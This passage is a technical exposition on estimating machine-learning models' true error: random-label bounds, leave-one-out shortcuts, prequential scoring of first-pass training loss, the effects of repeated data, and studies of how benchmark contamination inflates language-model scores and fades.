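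The next step is to estimate the error on the wrongly labelled half. E_random is roughly the average of the errors on the rightly and wrongly labelled halves, so the error on the wrongly labelled half is about 2E_random minus the error on the rightly labelled half. Items that received the right label by chance are just like the clean items, so E_clean can stand in for the error on the rightly labelled half. In the example, the error on the wrongly labelled half is about 0.94 − 0.02 = 0.92. The model gave the true answer to about 92% of those items even though it was trained on the opposite one. That limits the true error to about 8%, before adding the 5.7 points that allow for chance.

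Training a deep network does not normally find the classifier with the fewest errors, so the proof does not cover it. Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear models trained by gradient descent, provided that removing one item changes the model little on average. For deep networks, they have to assume the first step, that the network's error on wrongly labelled training items is no higher, up to chance, than its error on fresh items with wrong labels. This assumption is plausible because training on a label should normally make a network more likely to reproduce it. The bound also held in all their experiments.

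On IMDb film reviews, RATT predicted an accuracy of 79.8% for BERT, an early language model, and the actual accuracy was 88.04%. For tasks with more than two classes, the paper reports predictions without the allowance for chance. A residual network (a common type of image recogniser) had a predicted accuracy of 96.8% on MNIST and an actual accuracy of 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 76.4% and 88.9%. Subtracting the allowance for chance, which is 30.7 percentage points at 90% confidence, leaves a guarantee of only 45.7% for CIFAR-10. That is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but not precise enough to choose between good models.

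The random labels used in RATT can also lower a model's accuracy. The residual network could have reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 without them. In the worked example, labelling the 10,000 extra items correctly and using them as an ordinary test set would have reduced the allowance for chance from 5.7 points to about 1.2. RATT is therefore mainly useful when there are many inputs but few correct labels.

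The model may fit the clean items perfectly, but RATT gives a useful bound only if the model doesn't also fit the randomly labelled ones. Networks tend to learn correct labels before random ones, so developers can prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. If training continues until the network has learned every random label, the bound on its error rises to 100%. A low bound is evidence of good performance, but a high one doesn't show that the network is bad, because its overfitting may be benign.

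### Leaving one item out without retraining

Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a model on all items except one, tests it on that item, and repeats this for every item. Even if a model fits all its training items exactly, its leave-one-out error is usually not zero, because each test uses an item left out of training. Retraining a large model thousands of times is impractical, but for some models a formula gives the same error from a single fit.

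In ridge regression, the error on a left-out item equals its training error divided by one minus its leverage, which measures how strongly the item's own label affects its prediction. In an exact fit, the training error is zero and the leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes this apparent breakdown and gives an equivalent formula that avoids it.

The version for exact fits is easiest to see in a kernel model. Let K be the table of similarities between training items and y the list of their labels. The model gives each training item a weight, and its prediction for any input is the sum of the input's similarities to the training items, each multiplied by that item's weight. If K has an inverse, the weights K⁻¹y fit every label exactly. The error on item i when the model is trained without it is then

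(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The proof uses a technique that *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) describes for ridge regression. We fit the model without item i, then put the item back with the model's prediction for it as its label. The model already fits this label, so the item's weight is zero. Restoring the original label changes it by the left-out error, and changing label i by some amount changes weight i by that amount times (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The weight in the original fit, (K⁻¹y)ᵢ, is therefore the left-out error times (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, and dividing by (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ gives the formula.

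Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 1 to themselves. If both labels are 1, the model fits them exactly, and the left-out error for either is 0.1, because a model fitted to the other item alone predicts 0.9. If the labels are 1 and −1, the model still fits exactly, but the left-out errors are 1.9 and −1.9. The training error is zero in both cases, and only the left-out errors show whether similar items have similar labels. If all similarities between different items were zero, as in a lookup table, the left-out error would equal the label.

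Nearest-neighbour regression has a similar shortcut. According to *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024), the leave-one-out squared error with k neighbours equals the training squared error with k + 1 neighbours, multiplied by ((k + 1)/k)². With one neighbour, the training error is zero, but the leave-one-out error is four times the training error with two neighbours.

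The kernel calculation is feasible for medium-sized datasets. Zhang and colleagues solved for the weights on all 60,000 MNIST training images in under three minutes, although the table of similarities took up 30 gigabytes. Generalised cross-validation also has a version for exact fits, which replaces each (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ with its average over all items.

Theory also supports using the left-out error to estimate the true error. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* proves that the two converge for ridge regression with independent inputs of equal variance, as the numbers of items and parameters grow together. The proof requires a positive penalty, so it does not quite cover exact fits. The formula is exact only for kernel and linear models, which excludes neural networks whose internal features change during training. The estimate can also be too optimistic if the training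 set contains near-copies, because when one copy is left out, the other remains.

### Margin, sharpness and size

Researchers have looked for properties of a trained neural network that predict its error on fresh items. One is its margin on the training items, which is its score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. Another is sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Researchers expect a network that depends on finely tuned parameters to be more likely to have fitted noise. Other properties include the size of the parameters and the size of the function that the network computes.

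In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared 40 such measures. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. They stopped training at the same low training loss, because differences in the loss could themselves help to predict the gap between training and test error. They then scored each measure on how well it ranked the networks by that gap, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect).

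The correlation between a small margin and a large gap was only 0.124, which means that margin ranked about 56% of pairs correctly. A well-known measure built from the norms of the network's layers had a correlation of −0.537, so networks it rated as more complex tended to generalise better. The highest correlation in the main comparison was 0.484, or about 74% of pairs ranked correctly, for a version of sharpness that scales each change to the size of the parameter.

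For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their actual gaps with random noise added. The correlation was 0.438 with 5 percentage points of noise and 0.714 with 2 points. At a true error of 20%, a test on 64 fresh items has a standard error of 5 points, and a test on 400 has one of 2 points. So the best sharpness measure, which needs the whole training set, ranked the networks somewhat better than a test on 64 fresh items would. It did better when they compared only networks that differed in a single setting. Its correlation then averaged 0.516, compared with 0.487 for the ranking with 2 points of noise.

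A measure that predicts well on average can still fail consistently in particular cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Each measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting. Most measures handled changes in training set size well but did badly when the depth or width of the network changed.

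Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that some measures also change greatly when performance does not. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and measured its path norm, which combines the sizes of the parameters along every route from input to output. Switching from one common optimiser to another reduced the path norm on small training sets from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Lowering the new optimiser's learning rate tenfold brought it back to 100,000 or more. Test error barely changed. Some measures kept drifting even after the network had fitted every training item.

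A different measure, the probability that a network with random parameters would fit the training labels, did better in their experiments. The reasoning is close to that behind compression bounds, because an exact fit is stronger evidence if few random networks would have achieved it. The resulting bound correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty and rose smoothly as the researchers randomised more labels. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for a good training procedure as for a bad one. It also relies on an approximation that treats the network as extremely wide, which leaves out any learning of new features.

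In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from combining two measures, sharpness under fairly large parameter changes and the overall size of the network's outputs. If one network is lower than another on both, it should have the smaller gap between training and test loss. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, this prediction was wrong for only 1.5% of the pairs to which it applied, and for 2.1% when they pooled four architectures.

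These figures exclude every pair in which one network is sharper and the other has larger outputs, because the method makes no prediction for those pairs. They also concern loss rather than the share of mistakes. Large outputs increase the loss on a wrong answer, so the method may succeed partly by predicting overconfidence instead of error. For one architecture, a wide residual network without a common normalisation step, the prediction was wrong for 31% of pairs. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether better measurements would fix this or whether a further factor is missing, so anyone using the method on a new kind of network would still need to check it on fresh items.

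## Scoring each item before the model learns from it

The measures in the previous section are meant to estimate a model's true error from items it has already fitted. It is easier to score each item before the model first trains on it. A developer can run the model on the item, record the loss and then update the model. Because the model had not yet trained on the item, the recorded loss is as good as one from a test set, and the item still contributes to training.

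In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician Philip Dawid called this approach to statistics "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In a later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid compares it with cross-validation. Neither method uses an item to predict itself, but cross-validation can use two items to predict each other, while prequential scoring can only use the earlier item to predict the later one.

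In 1999 Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, introduced a version called progressive validation. It trains a model on part of the data, then tests it on each remaining item in turn before adding that item to the training set. In an experiment on artificial data, progressive validation with 15 items produced a better model and a better error estimate than an ordinary split of 19 items, nine for training and ten for testing.

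### Why the score is unbiased

Let h₀ be the model at the start and hₜ the model after it has learned from t items. The model hₜ₋₁ answers item t, and its loss ℓₜ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. Suppose that the items are independent draws from one source, and let R(hₜ₋₁) be the model's true error on that source. Given the first t − 1 items, hₜ₋₁ is fixed, and item t is a random draw that had no influence on it. So

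E[ℓₜ | items 1 to t − 1] = R(hₜ₋₁).

Averaging over all n items and taking expectations gives

E[(1/n) Σ ℓₜ] = E[(1/n) Σ R(hₜ₋₁)].

The average recorded loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average true error of the models h₀ to hₙ₋₁. This holds for any learning procedure, including the lookup table, and any number of parameters. If the answers are coin flips and no question repeats, the table has not yet stored an item's answer when that item is first scored, so it scores about 50% on the first pass and would score 100% on a second.

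The losses are not independent, because an early item affects every later model. But the difference ℓₜ − R(hₜ₋₁) has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier, which makes these differences uncorrelated. They average out much as independent errors would. Blum and colleagues prove that Hoeffding's inequality still applies. The earlier bound for a list of M models therefore holds with M = 1, because nobody used an item to choose the model that answered it. Except with probability δ, the average true error exceeds the average recorded loss by at most

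ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/20,000), or about 1.22 percentage points. If the models got 10% of the items wrong, their average true error is at most about 11.2%. A margin that holds in both directions at once is slightly wider, at 1.36 points.

In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile prove a similar bound with a margin of about 2.4 points for the same 10,000 items. Their margin is twice as wide because their bound lets each difference range from −1 to 1, even though the difference can only vary over an interval of length 1 once the earlier items are given.

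### Which model the score describes

The prequential score averages the errors of the models produced during training, but the developer usually wants to know the error of the final model, hₙ. That model isn't part of the average, because it has already trained on every item. Suppose the error after t items is 1/√(t + 1). Over 10,000 items, the average error is 1.99%, but the final model's error is 1.00%. The prequential score overstates the final model's error here, whereas an ordinary training score would understate it. The prequential score could also understate it if something went wrong late in training and made the final model worse than the earlier ones.

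Online-to-batch conversion deals with this by building a model to which the score does apply. Dekel and Singer, in *Data-Driven Online to Batch Conversions*, describe three ways to combine the successive models:

- Sampling picks one of the models at random for each new question. The true error of this mixture is exactly the average true error, so the bound applies to it directly.
- Averaging combines the models' predictions. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the loss of the average prediction is never more than the average loss.
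- Voting takes the most common answer. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the models must be wrong, so the error is at most twice the average.

Blum and colleagues also show that the prequential estimate has no more sampling variance than a test of the finished mixture on n new items. If half of the models have an error of 50% and half have 10%, the prequential estimate's variance per item is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.17. The mixture's error is 30%, so the variance per item when testing it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

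A developer who wants a single model can choose one from the sequence. *From On-Line to Batch Learning* proposes testing all of them on further items and keeping the best. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues need no extra items because they test each model on the training items that came after it. They add a penalty that grows as fewer items remain, since a late model could do well on a few items by luck. With 10,000 training items, testing every model this way takes about 50 million predictions.

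Leaving out the early models, which are usually poor, takes less work. In the example above, the average error over the second half of training is 1.17%, much closer to the final 1.00%, but the margin grows from 1.22 points to 1.73 because the average covers only 5,000 items. Dekel and Singer use the recorded losses to choose where the average starts, which requires a bound that covers every possible starting point.

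### The first pass of a language model

Ordinary training code already produces a prequential score. For each batch of text, it computes the loss with the current parameters and then uses that loss to update them. The training loss that developers plot is therefore a test loss, as long as the model has not seen the text before.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, relies on this in its analysis of how to divide computation between model size and data. The analysis uses the smoothed training loss, which a footnote calls an unbiased estimate of the test loss because the models trained on fewer tokens than the corpus contained. Smoothing averages the loss over neighbouring training steps, so the result describes the models around one point in training instead of all of them since the start. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal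 Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports a direct check in which the smoothed training loss matched the validation loss roughly to within the validation loss's sampling error, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002.

This match depends on the validation text coming from the same source as the training text. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the best smoothed training loss was 2.279, while the best validation loss was 2.038. Overfitting would have made the training loss lower than the validation loss, so the most likely explanation is that the validation text was easier to predict. Both losses were still lowest at the same learning rate and batch size, so the training loss was good evidence of how the settings ranked, even though its value did not match the validation loss.

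The 1.22-point margin does not apply directly to language models either, because tokens in the same document are not independent draws and the loss −ln(p) has no upper limit. With billions of tokens, chance variation is small anyway. More importantly, the score measures how well the model predicts the next token of its training mix, not how well it does on a benchmark.

Some current models train only on a first pass through their data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on 400 billion tokens from a mix of about 450 billion, so training covered 0.89 of each source and no document came up twice. Its developers also shuffled the documents, which matters because the argument holds only if the next item is a random draw.

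### What breaks it

An epoch is one pass through the training data. From the second epoch on, the model has already learned from each item, so the training loss becomes an ordinary training score and can rank models in the wrong order. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models trained on fewer unique tokens, with more repetition, had a lower training loss, but on the web corpus OSCAR they had a higher validation loss, though a few repeats made little difference.

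With enough repetition, validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found this in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, where they trained language models on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a steeper rise on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. In a single run of a model with 336 million parameters, validation loss rose from a minimum of 4.89 nats after about five epochs to 7.61 after 32.

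Developers of large models use far more text and far fewer epochs, but they no longer train for only one. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) says that early large language models mostly trained for a single epoch, and that repetition has spread as high-quality human text has become scarce. It also notes that Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that trained for four epochs on 570 billion unique tokens.

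The repetition is often uneven. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the best web text and synthetic text for several epochs and leaving out the medium-quality text. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes repeating higher-quality documents more often. Some data can therefore be repeated heavily even when the average is close to one epoch. The models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) were trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones, but according to the report, an early mixture repeated its most valuable subsets excessively.

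Developers can still get a valid score in these cases by recording the loss on each document only the first time the model processes it. The proof requires the scored item to be new and randomly drawn, but the model can have trained on other items any number of times.

**Duplicated documents.** If a document appears twice in the data, only the first copy gets a valid score. Suppose 5% of tokens have an earlier copy, and having seen that copy lowers the model's loss on them by 1 nat. The average loss is then 0.05 nats too low, many times the sampling error of 0.001 to 0.002 reported above. The bias also changes during training, because more and more documents have an earlier copy, although the model may partly forget copies it saw long ago. Some of the fall in training loss can therefore come from recognising copies.

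OPEN-1B's developers never drew the same document twice, but they relied on each source's existing deduplication and did not check for duplicates across sources. Two of the sources consist of web pages, so the same page could be in both. Filters for copied text also miss documents that convey the same content in different words.

The proof assumes that all the data comes from a single source. If the mix of sources changes, each recorded loss is still a fair test of the current model on the current mix, but losses from before and after the change aren't comparable. Many developers now change the mix near the end of training. After four epochs of web text, the Loopie training run switched to a mix that included 28% instruction-style data, 21% code and 10% mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a separate late mix in which some sources repeat two to four times. If the new text is easier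 to predict, the training loss will drop at the switch even if the model has learned nothing. To track progress across the change, developers have to score the model on a fixed set of held-out text.

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt such as a mathematics problem, samples several answers, rewards the right ones and updates the model. When training reuses prompts, the reward from the first use of each prompt is a fair score because the model has not yet been updated on that prompt, unless the problem was already in the pretraining data. The score's margin of error depends mainly on the number of prompts, since eight answers to the same problem all share its difficulty.

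With 10,000 prompts and 100 prompts per update, the model has trained on every prompt after 100 updates. If training continues, a rising reward can mean that the model is getting better at solving problems or that it is learning the answers to these particular problems. Developers cannot tell which from the training curve alone, so they need prompts kept out of training.

### Reused data compared with endless fresh data

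Reusing data makes the training score uninformative, but it does not necessarily make the model much worse. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) tested this with image classifiers in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. In their "Real World", a network trains repeatedly on the same limited set of images. In their "Ideal World", the same network trains for the same number of steps but gets fresh images at every step. Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021) point out in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that training error and test error are the same in the Ideal World.

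Matching 100 epochs on 50,000 images requires 5 million fresh images, far more than CIFAR-10 contains. The researchers therefore built CIFAR-5m, a set of about 6 million similar images made by an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labeled by a classifier with 98.5% accuracy. They measured soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the right class, and stopped each comparison once the Real World network's training error fell below 1%.

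The test soft-errors in the two worlds were close for a range of standard architectures, and often within 3% of each other for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters. Another experiment used real photographs of hunting dogs and birds. The Real World networks trained for 120 epochs on 10,000 photographs. The Ideal World networks trained on all 155,000 available photographs but made up to eight passes over them, with different random crops, so their data were only approximately fresh.

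A convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one with 1.17 billion both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on test images. It also learned much faster in the Ideal World, where the two networks' prequential scores would have ranked them correctly. Scoring networks this way helps explain why those that fit their training data equally well can differ so much on new data. It isn't a practical way to evaluate a model, since anyone with 5 million labelled images could hold some back for testing.

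Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps between the two worlds when the training set was small and when the images were not randomly changed, such as by cropping and flipping. In a linear regression with 1,000 input dimensions and 20 training items, the Ideal World model did much better. The gap can also be large when test error rises and falls during training. Even where soft-error was close in the two worlds, test loss differed greatly, because networks that train to convergence on reused data become overconfident. The synthetic images are another weakness, since the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 and may produce less variety than 5 million real photographs would.

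Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, made the same kind of comparison for language models with 23 to 361 million parameters. They compared R epochs over U unique tokens with a single pass over R × U fresh tokens. The extra loss on held-out text from reusing data was approximately

0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) / (unique tokens per parameter).

For four epochs with 20 unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.15 and the extra loss is only about 0.003 bits per byte. With two unique tokens per parameter, z is 1.5 and the extra loss is about 0.03. By another measure, a second-epoch token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens for learning. So a model can learn almost as much from a second epoch as from new text, but its training loss in that epoch is no longer a valid test score.

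The number of useful epochs depends on the amount of data relative to the model's size. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique data fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique data in proportion to model size, the best number barely changed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) likewise found that larger datasets can be repeated more times before training falls clearly behind a single pass over fresh data. The order of the repeats matters too. With the same number of repeats, going over one portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

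## Repeated exposure to test items and how its effect fades

The multi-epoch experiments in the previous section repeated the whole training set. A leaked benchmark makes up only a tiny part of the training data, and the model may see each item a few times among billions of other tokens. To measure how much this raises a score, several groups have deliberately added test items to the training data, controlling how often the model sees each item or what share of the data the items make up.

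### Multiple-choice questions seen 4 to 144 times

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained language models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on filtered web text. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and divided them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others, with their correct answers, at random places in the text, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times each. The option to which a model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer.

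The table gives the percentage of right answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 36 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |

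Four exposures to a question raise accuracy on it by about 6 percentage points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the largest. After 144 exposures, all four models get about 96% right, although the smallest and largest differ by ten points on unseen questions.

Every model trains on all the contaminated groups at once, so the comparison is fair only if seeing one question doesn't help with another. Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions, then checked whether training on the contaminated questions helped with unseen ones. A model that had reached over 97% on its contaminated questions scored 42.2% on 10,000 unseen ones, compared with 41.9% for a model with no contamination, so the gain was memorisation. The gain did extend to unseen questions in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. They trained a much more capable model directly on one benchmark, whose items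 may also have more in common than these filtered questions.

The models in the table differ in both size and amount of training data. When Bordt and colleagues trained every size on the same 7 billion tokens, seeing a question four times raised the score of the 124-million-parameter model by 5 points and that of the 1.6-billion-parameter model by 20. They also varied the amount of data while keeping the model at 124 million parameters. The Chinchilla multiple is the number of training tokens divided by the compute-optimal number, which is about 20 per parameter. Seeing a question 12 times raised the score by 18 points at a multiple of 2, but produced no detectable gain at a multiple of 15. Many released models are in this higher range, with multiples of 17.5 for OLMo-7B and over 10 for Llama 3 70B.

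### How the advantage fades

To see why extra data weakens contamination, the researchers trained the smallest model to a multiple of 15 and inserted every copy of the test questions between multiples 1 and 2. At a multiple of 3, every contaminated group still had an advantage. At 7, none did, not even the group whose questions the model had seen 144 times. That group had 2,000 questions, so sampling error is about two points either way and could have hidden a small remaining advantage.

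The effect keeps fading only if the later training text is new. When the researchers instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the contaminated stretch, the advantage in loss levelled off above zero. This may explain why some earlier studies, which trained for many epochs on one dataset, found that models never completely forgot some examples. It also means that developers who repeat their best data for several epochs can't rely on as much forgetting as their total token count suggests.

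Bordt and colleagues then tried a larger model, OLMo-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. They inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained checkpoint, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 25,000 steps of further normal training (13% of the steps left in the original run), 87% of the gain had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer significantly different from those of the uncontaminated model, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PiQA.

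Contamination has a more lasting effect when it is spread out over training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted test sentences and their reference translations into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the reference. In one case with 100 copies of German–English test pairs, an early burst of contamination caused a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over about the next 100,000 steps. A late burst caused a smaller spike but left a larger advantage at the end of training. Copies scattered between 30% and 90% of the way through training left the largest advantage.

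Bordt and colleagues likewise found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads any copies of benchmark questions in the same way and can make scores on ordinary benchmarks less reliable.

### Forgetting and weight decay

Part of the fading follows from how developers update their models. Most use an optimiser such as AdamW, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay) and then adds a new update. If θₜ is the vector of parameters after step t, γₜ the learning rate, λ the weight decay and gₜ the update direction computed from the current batch, then

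θₜ = (1 − γₜλ)θₜ₋₁ − γₜgₜ.

Every later step multiplies an earlier update by another factor slightly below 1. After two steps, for example,

θ₂ = (1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₁λ)θ₀ − (1 − γ₂λ)γ₁g₁ − γ₂g₂.

In general, the update from step s still counts at step T with the weight

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − γ_Tλ).

Bordt and colleagues call this product the cumulative weight decay. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, w is at most exp(−λγ̄n), where n is the number of steps since the update and γ̄ is the average learning rate over them. The weight has therefore fallen to ε or less once

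n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (λγ̄).

With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, λγ̄ is 0.00003. Since ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, the weight falls to 5% when n is about 100,000 steps. Learning rates usually fall towards the end of training, which slows the decay. At an average rate of 0.00003, the same reduction would take a million steps, so this process does little to remove the effect of test items that appear late in training.

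The formula needs only the learning rates and the weight decay, so we can apply it to models too expensive to retrain. By this calculation, weight decay had removed almost all of the direct contribution of updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training by the time training ended. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, the same was true of only the first 10%.

The weight w measures only the direct contribution of the update at step s, so a small w does not prove that the model has forgotten the data from that step. The update also changed the parameters from which the optimiser computed every later update, so its influence can persist through those later updates. Small weights can also add up over many copies. If 144 updates all pushed the model towards the same answer and each kept 5% of its weight, together they would count for about seven fresh ones.

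Without weight decay, w is always 1 and the formula predicts no forgetting, but Bordt and colleagues still observed some, presumably because new updates interfere with old ones. When they tried four weight decay settings on the 124-million-parameter model, stronger decay led to faster forgetting, and forgetting was always faster than the formula predicted. They therefore propose the cumulative weight decay as a rough lower limit on the speed of forgetting. There is little evidence that this limit applies to a model thousands of times larger.

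### Memorised solutions to mathematics problems

Contamination can raise a multiple-choice score by making the right option only slightly more probable than the others. A written solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token may spoil it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how contamination affects written solutions, using MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 5,000 test items. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, with a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

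With up to 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum.

The loss on the test solutions reacted much sooner. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without contamination, E was 3.594 nats. With a single copy of the test set in the data, almost every model already had a loss below that. On this estimate, one copy helped more than unlimited computation on clean text would have.

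The estimate of E comes from only five model sizes and assumes that the curve keeps its shape indefinitely. A loss of 3.594 nats is comparable to choosing among 36 equally likely tokens, which seems too high to be a real limit on predicting mathematical text. This makes the comparison with infinite computation doubtful, but it doesn't cast doubt on the drop in loss. One copy can clearly affect a model's predictions while barely changing its score.

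To find out what the high-scoring models had learned, Schaeffer and colleagues altered the test problems in two ways. They reworded some without changing the numbers or logic, and in others they kept the wording but changed the numbers, and therefore the answers. Accuracy fell to at most 0.04% on both versions at every dose. The failure on reworded problems is more striking because the stored solutions would still have been right, but the models had tied each one to the exact wording of its problem.

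The uncontaminated models also solved almost none of the altered problems. The collapse therefore shows that these small models' gains came from memorisation, but it does not show what would happen to a model that can do mathematics. Such a model might memorise the original solutions and still solve many of the altered problems.

**Temperature and length.** The sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Suppose a model has memorised a solution well enough to give each right token a probability of 99%. It reproduces the solution perfectly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its chance of reproducing 100 tokens without a deviation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 400 tokens it is under 2%.

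In the experiments, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Models trained on 1,000 copies were about 40 times less accurate at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, and no more accurate than uncontaminated models. For models trained on 10 copies or fewer, accuracy fell by only about half. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of the largest model, trained on 316 copies, by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

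A real model becomes more confident as it reproduces a memorised solution, because each token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token t was usually close to E + A·t^(−α), with constants fitted separately for each model. The probability of sampling the whole solution is e^(−S), where S is the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, and long solutions become practically impossible to reproduce. If E is close to zero, the result depends on α. When α is at or below 1, S keeps growing and the probability still falls towards zero, though more slowly. When α is above 1, as happened at high doses, S approaches a limit, so the model can reproduce even very long solutions with a fairly constant probability.

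The researchers describe high-temperature sampling as a "truth serum" that removes the benefit of contamination. It did so here, but these models had almost no real mathematical ability to lose. To use temperature as a test for contamination, evaluators would also have to know how much accuracy a capable, uncontaminated model loses at high temperature.

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained some models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, keeping the number of copies of the test problems fixed and adding only new text. This lowered the loss on those problems for models with little contamination but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the memorised solutions became a smaller part of the data. They trained the models without weight decay, so the effect of this dilution does not depend on it.

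Similarly, fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those that had seen more. But fine-tuning lowered the loss on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while losing their memorised solutions, so a worse test result after sensible training can indicate earlier contamination.

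### Dose, capacity and incentive

Seeing a question 12 times raised one model's score by 30 points but had no measurable effect on another's. *The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper by several of the researchers behind the MATH experiments, proposes an explanation for the difference. How much of a test set a model memorises depends on its capacity, measured by its number of parameters, and on its incentive, which is how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss. The paper uses "dose" to mean the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark.

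Memorising test items lowers the average training loss by s × d, where s is their share of the training tokens and d is the drop in loss on each of those tokens, in nats. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used for the 344-million-parameter model. If d is 3 nats, memorising them lowers the average loss by 0.06 nats. For the 34-million-parameter model, the same 100 copies make up a fifth of the training data. One copy of 10,000 multiple-choice questions is only 0.003% of the compute-optimal data for a 774-million-parameter model, and memorising it would lower the average loss by about 0.0001 nats. Adding fresh text lowers s without changing the number of copies.

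The effect of repetition also depends on what the test requires. Ten copies of MATH are a far larger share of the data than four copies of the multiple-choice questions, but they raised the score less because reproducing a solution is much harder than recognising the correct option.

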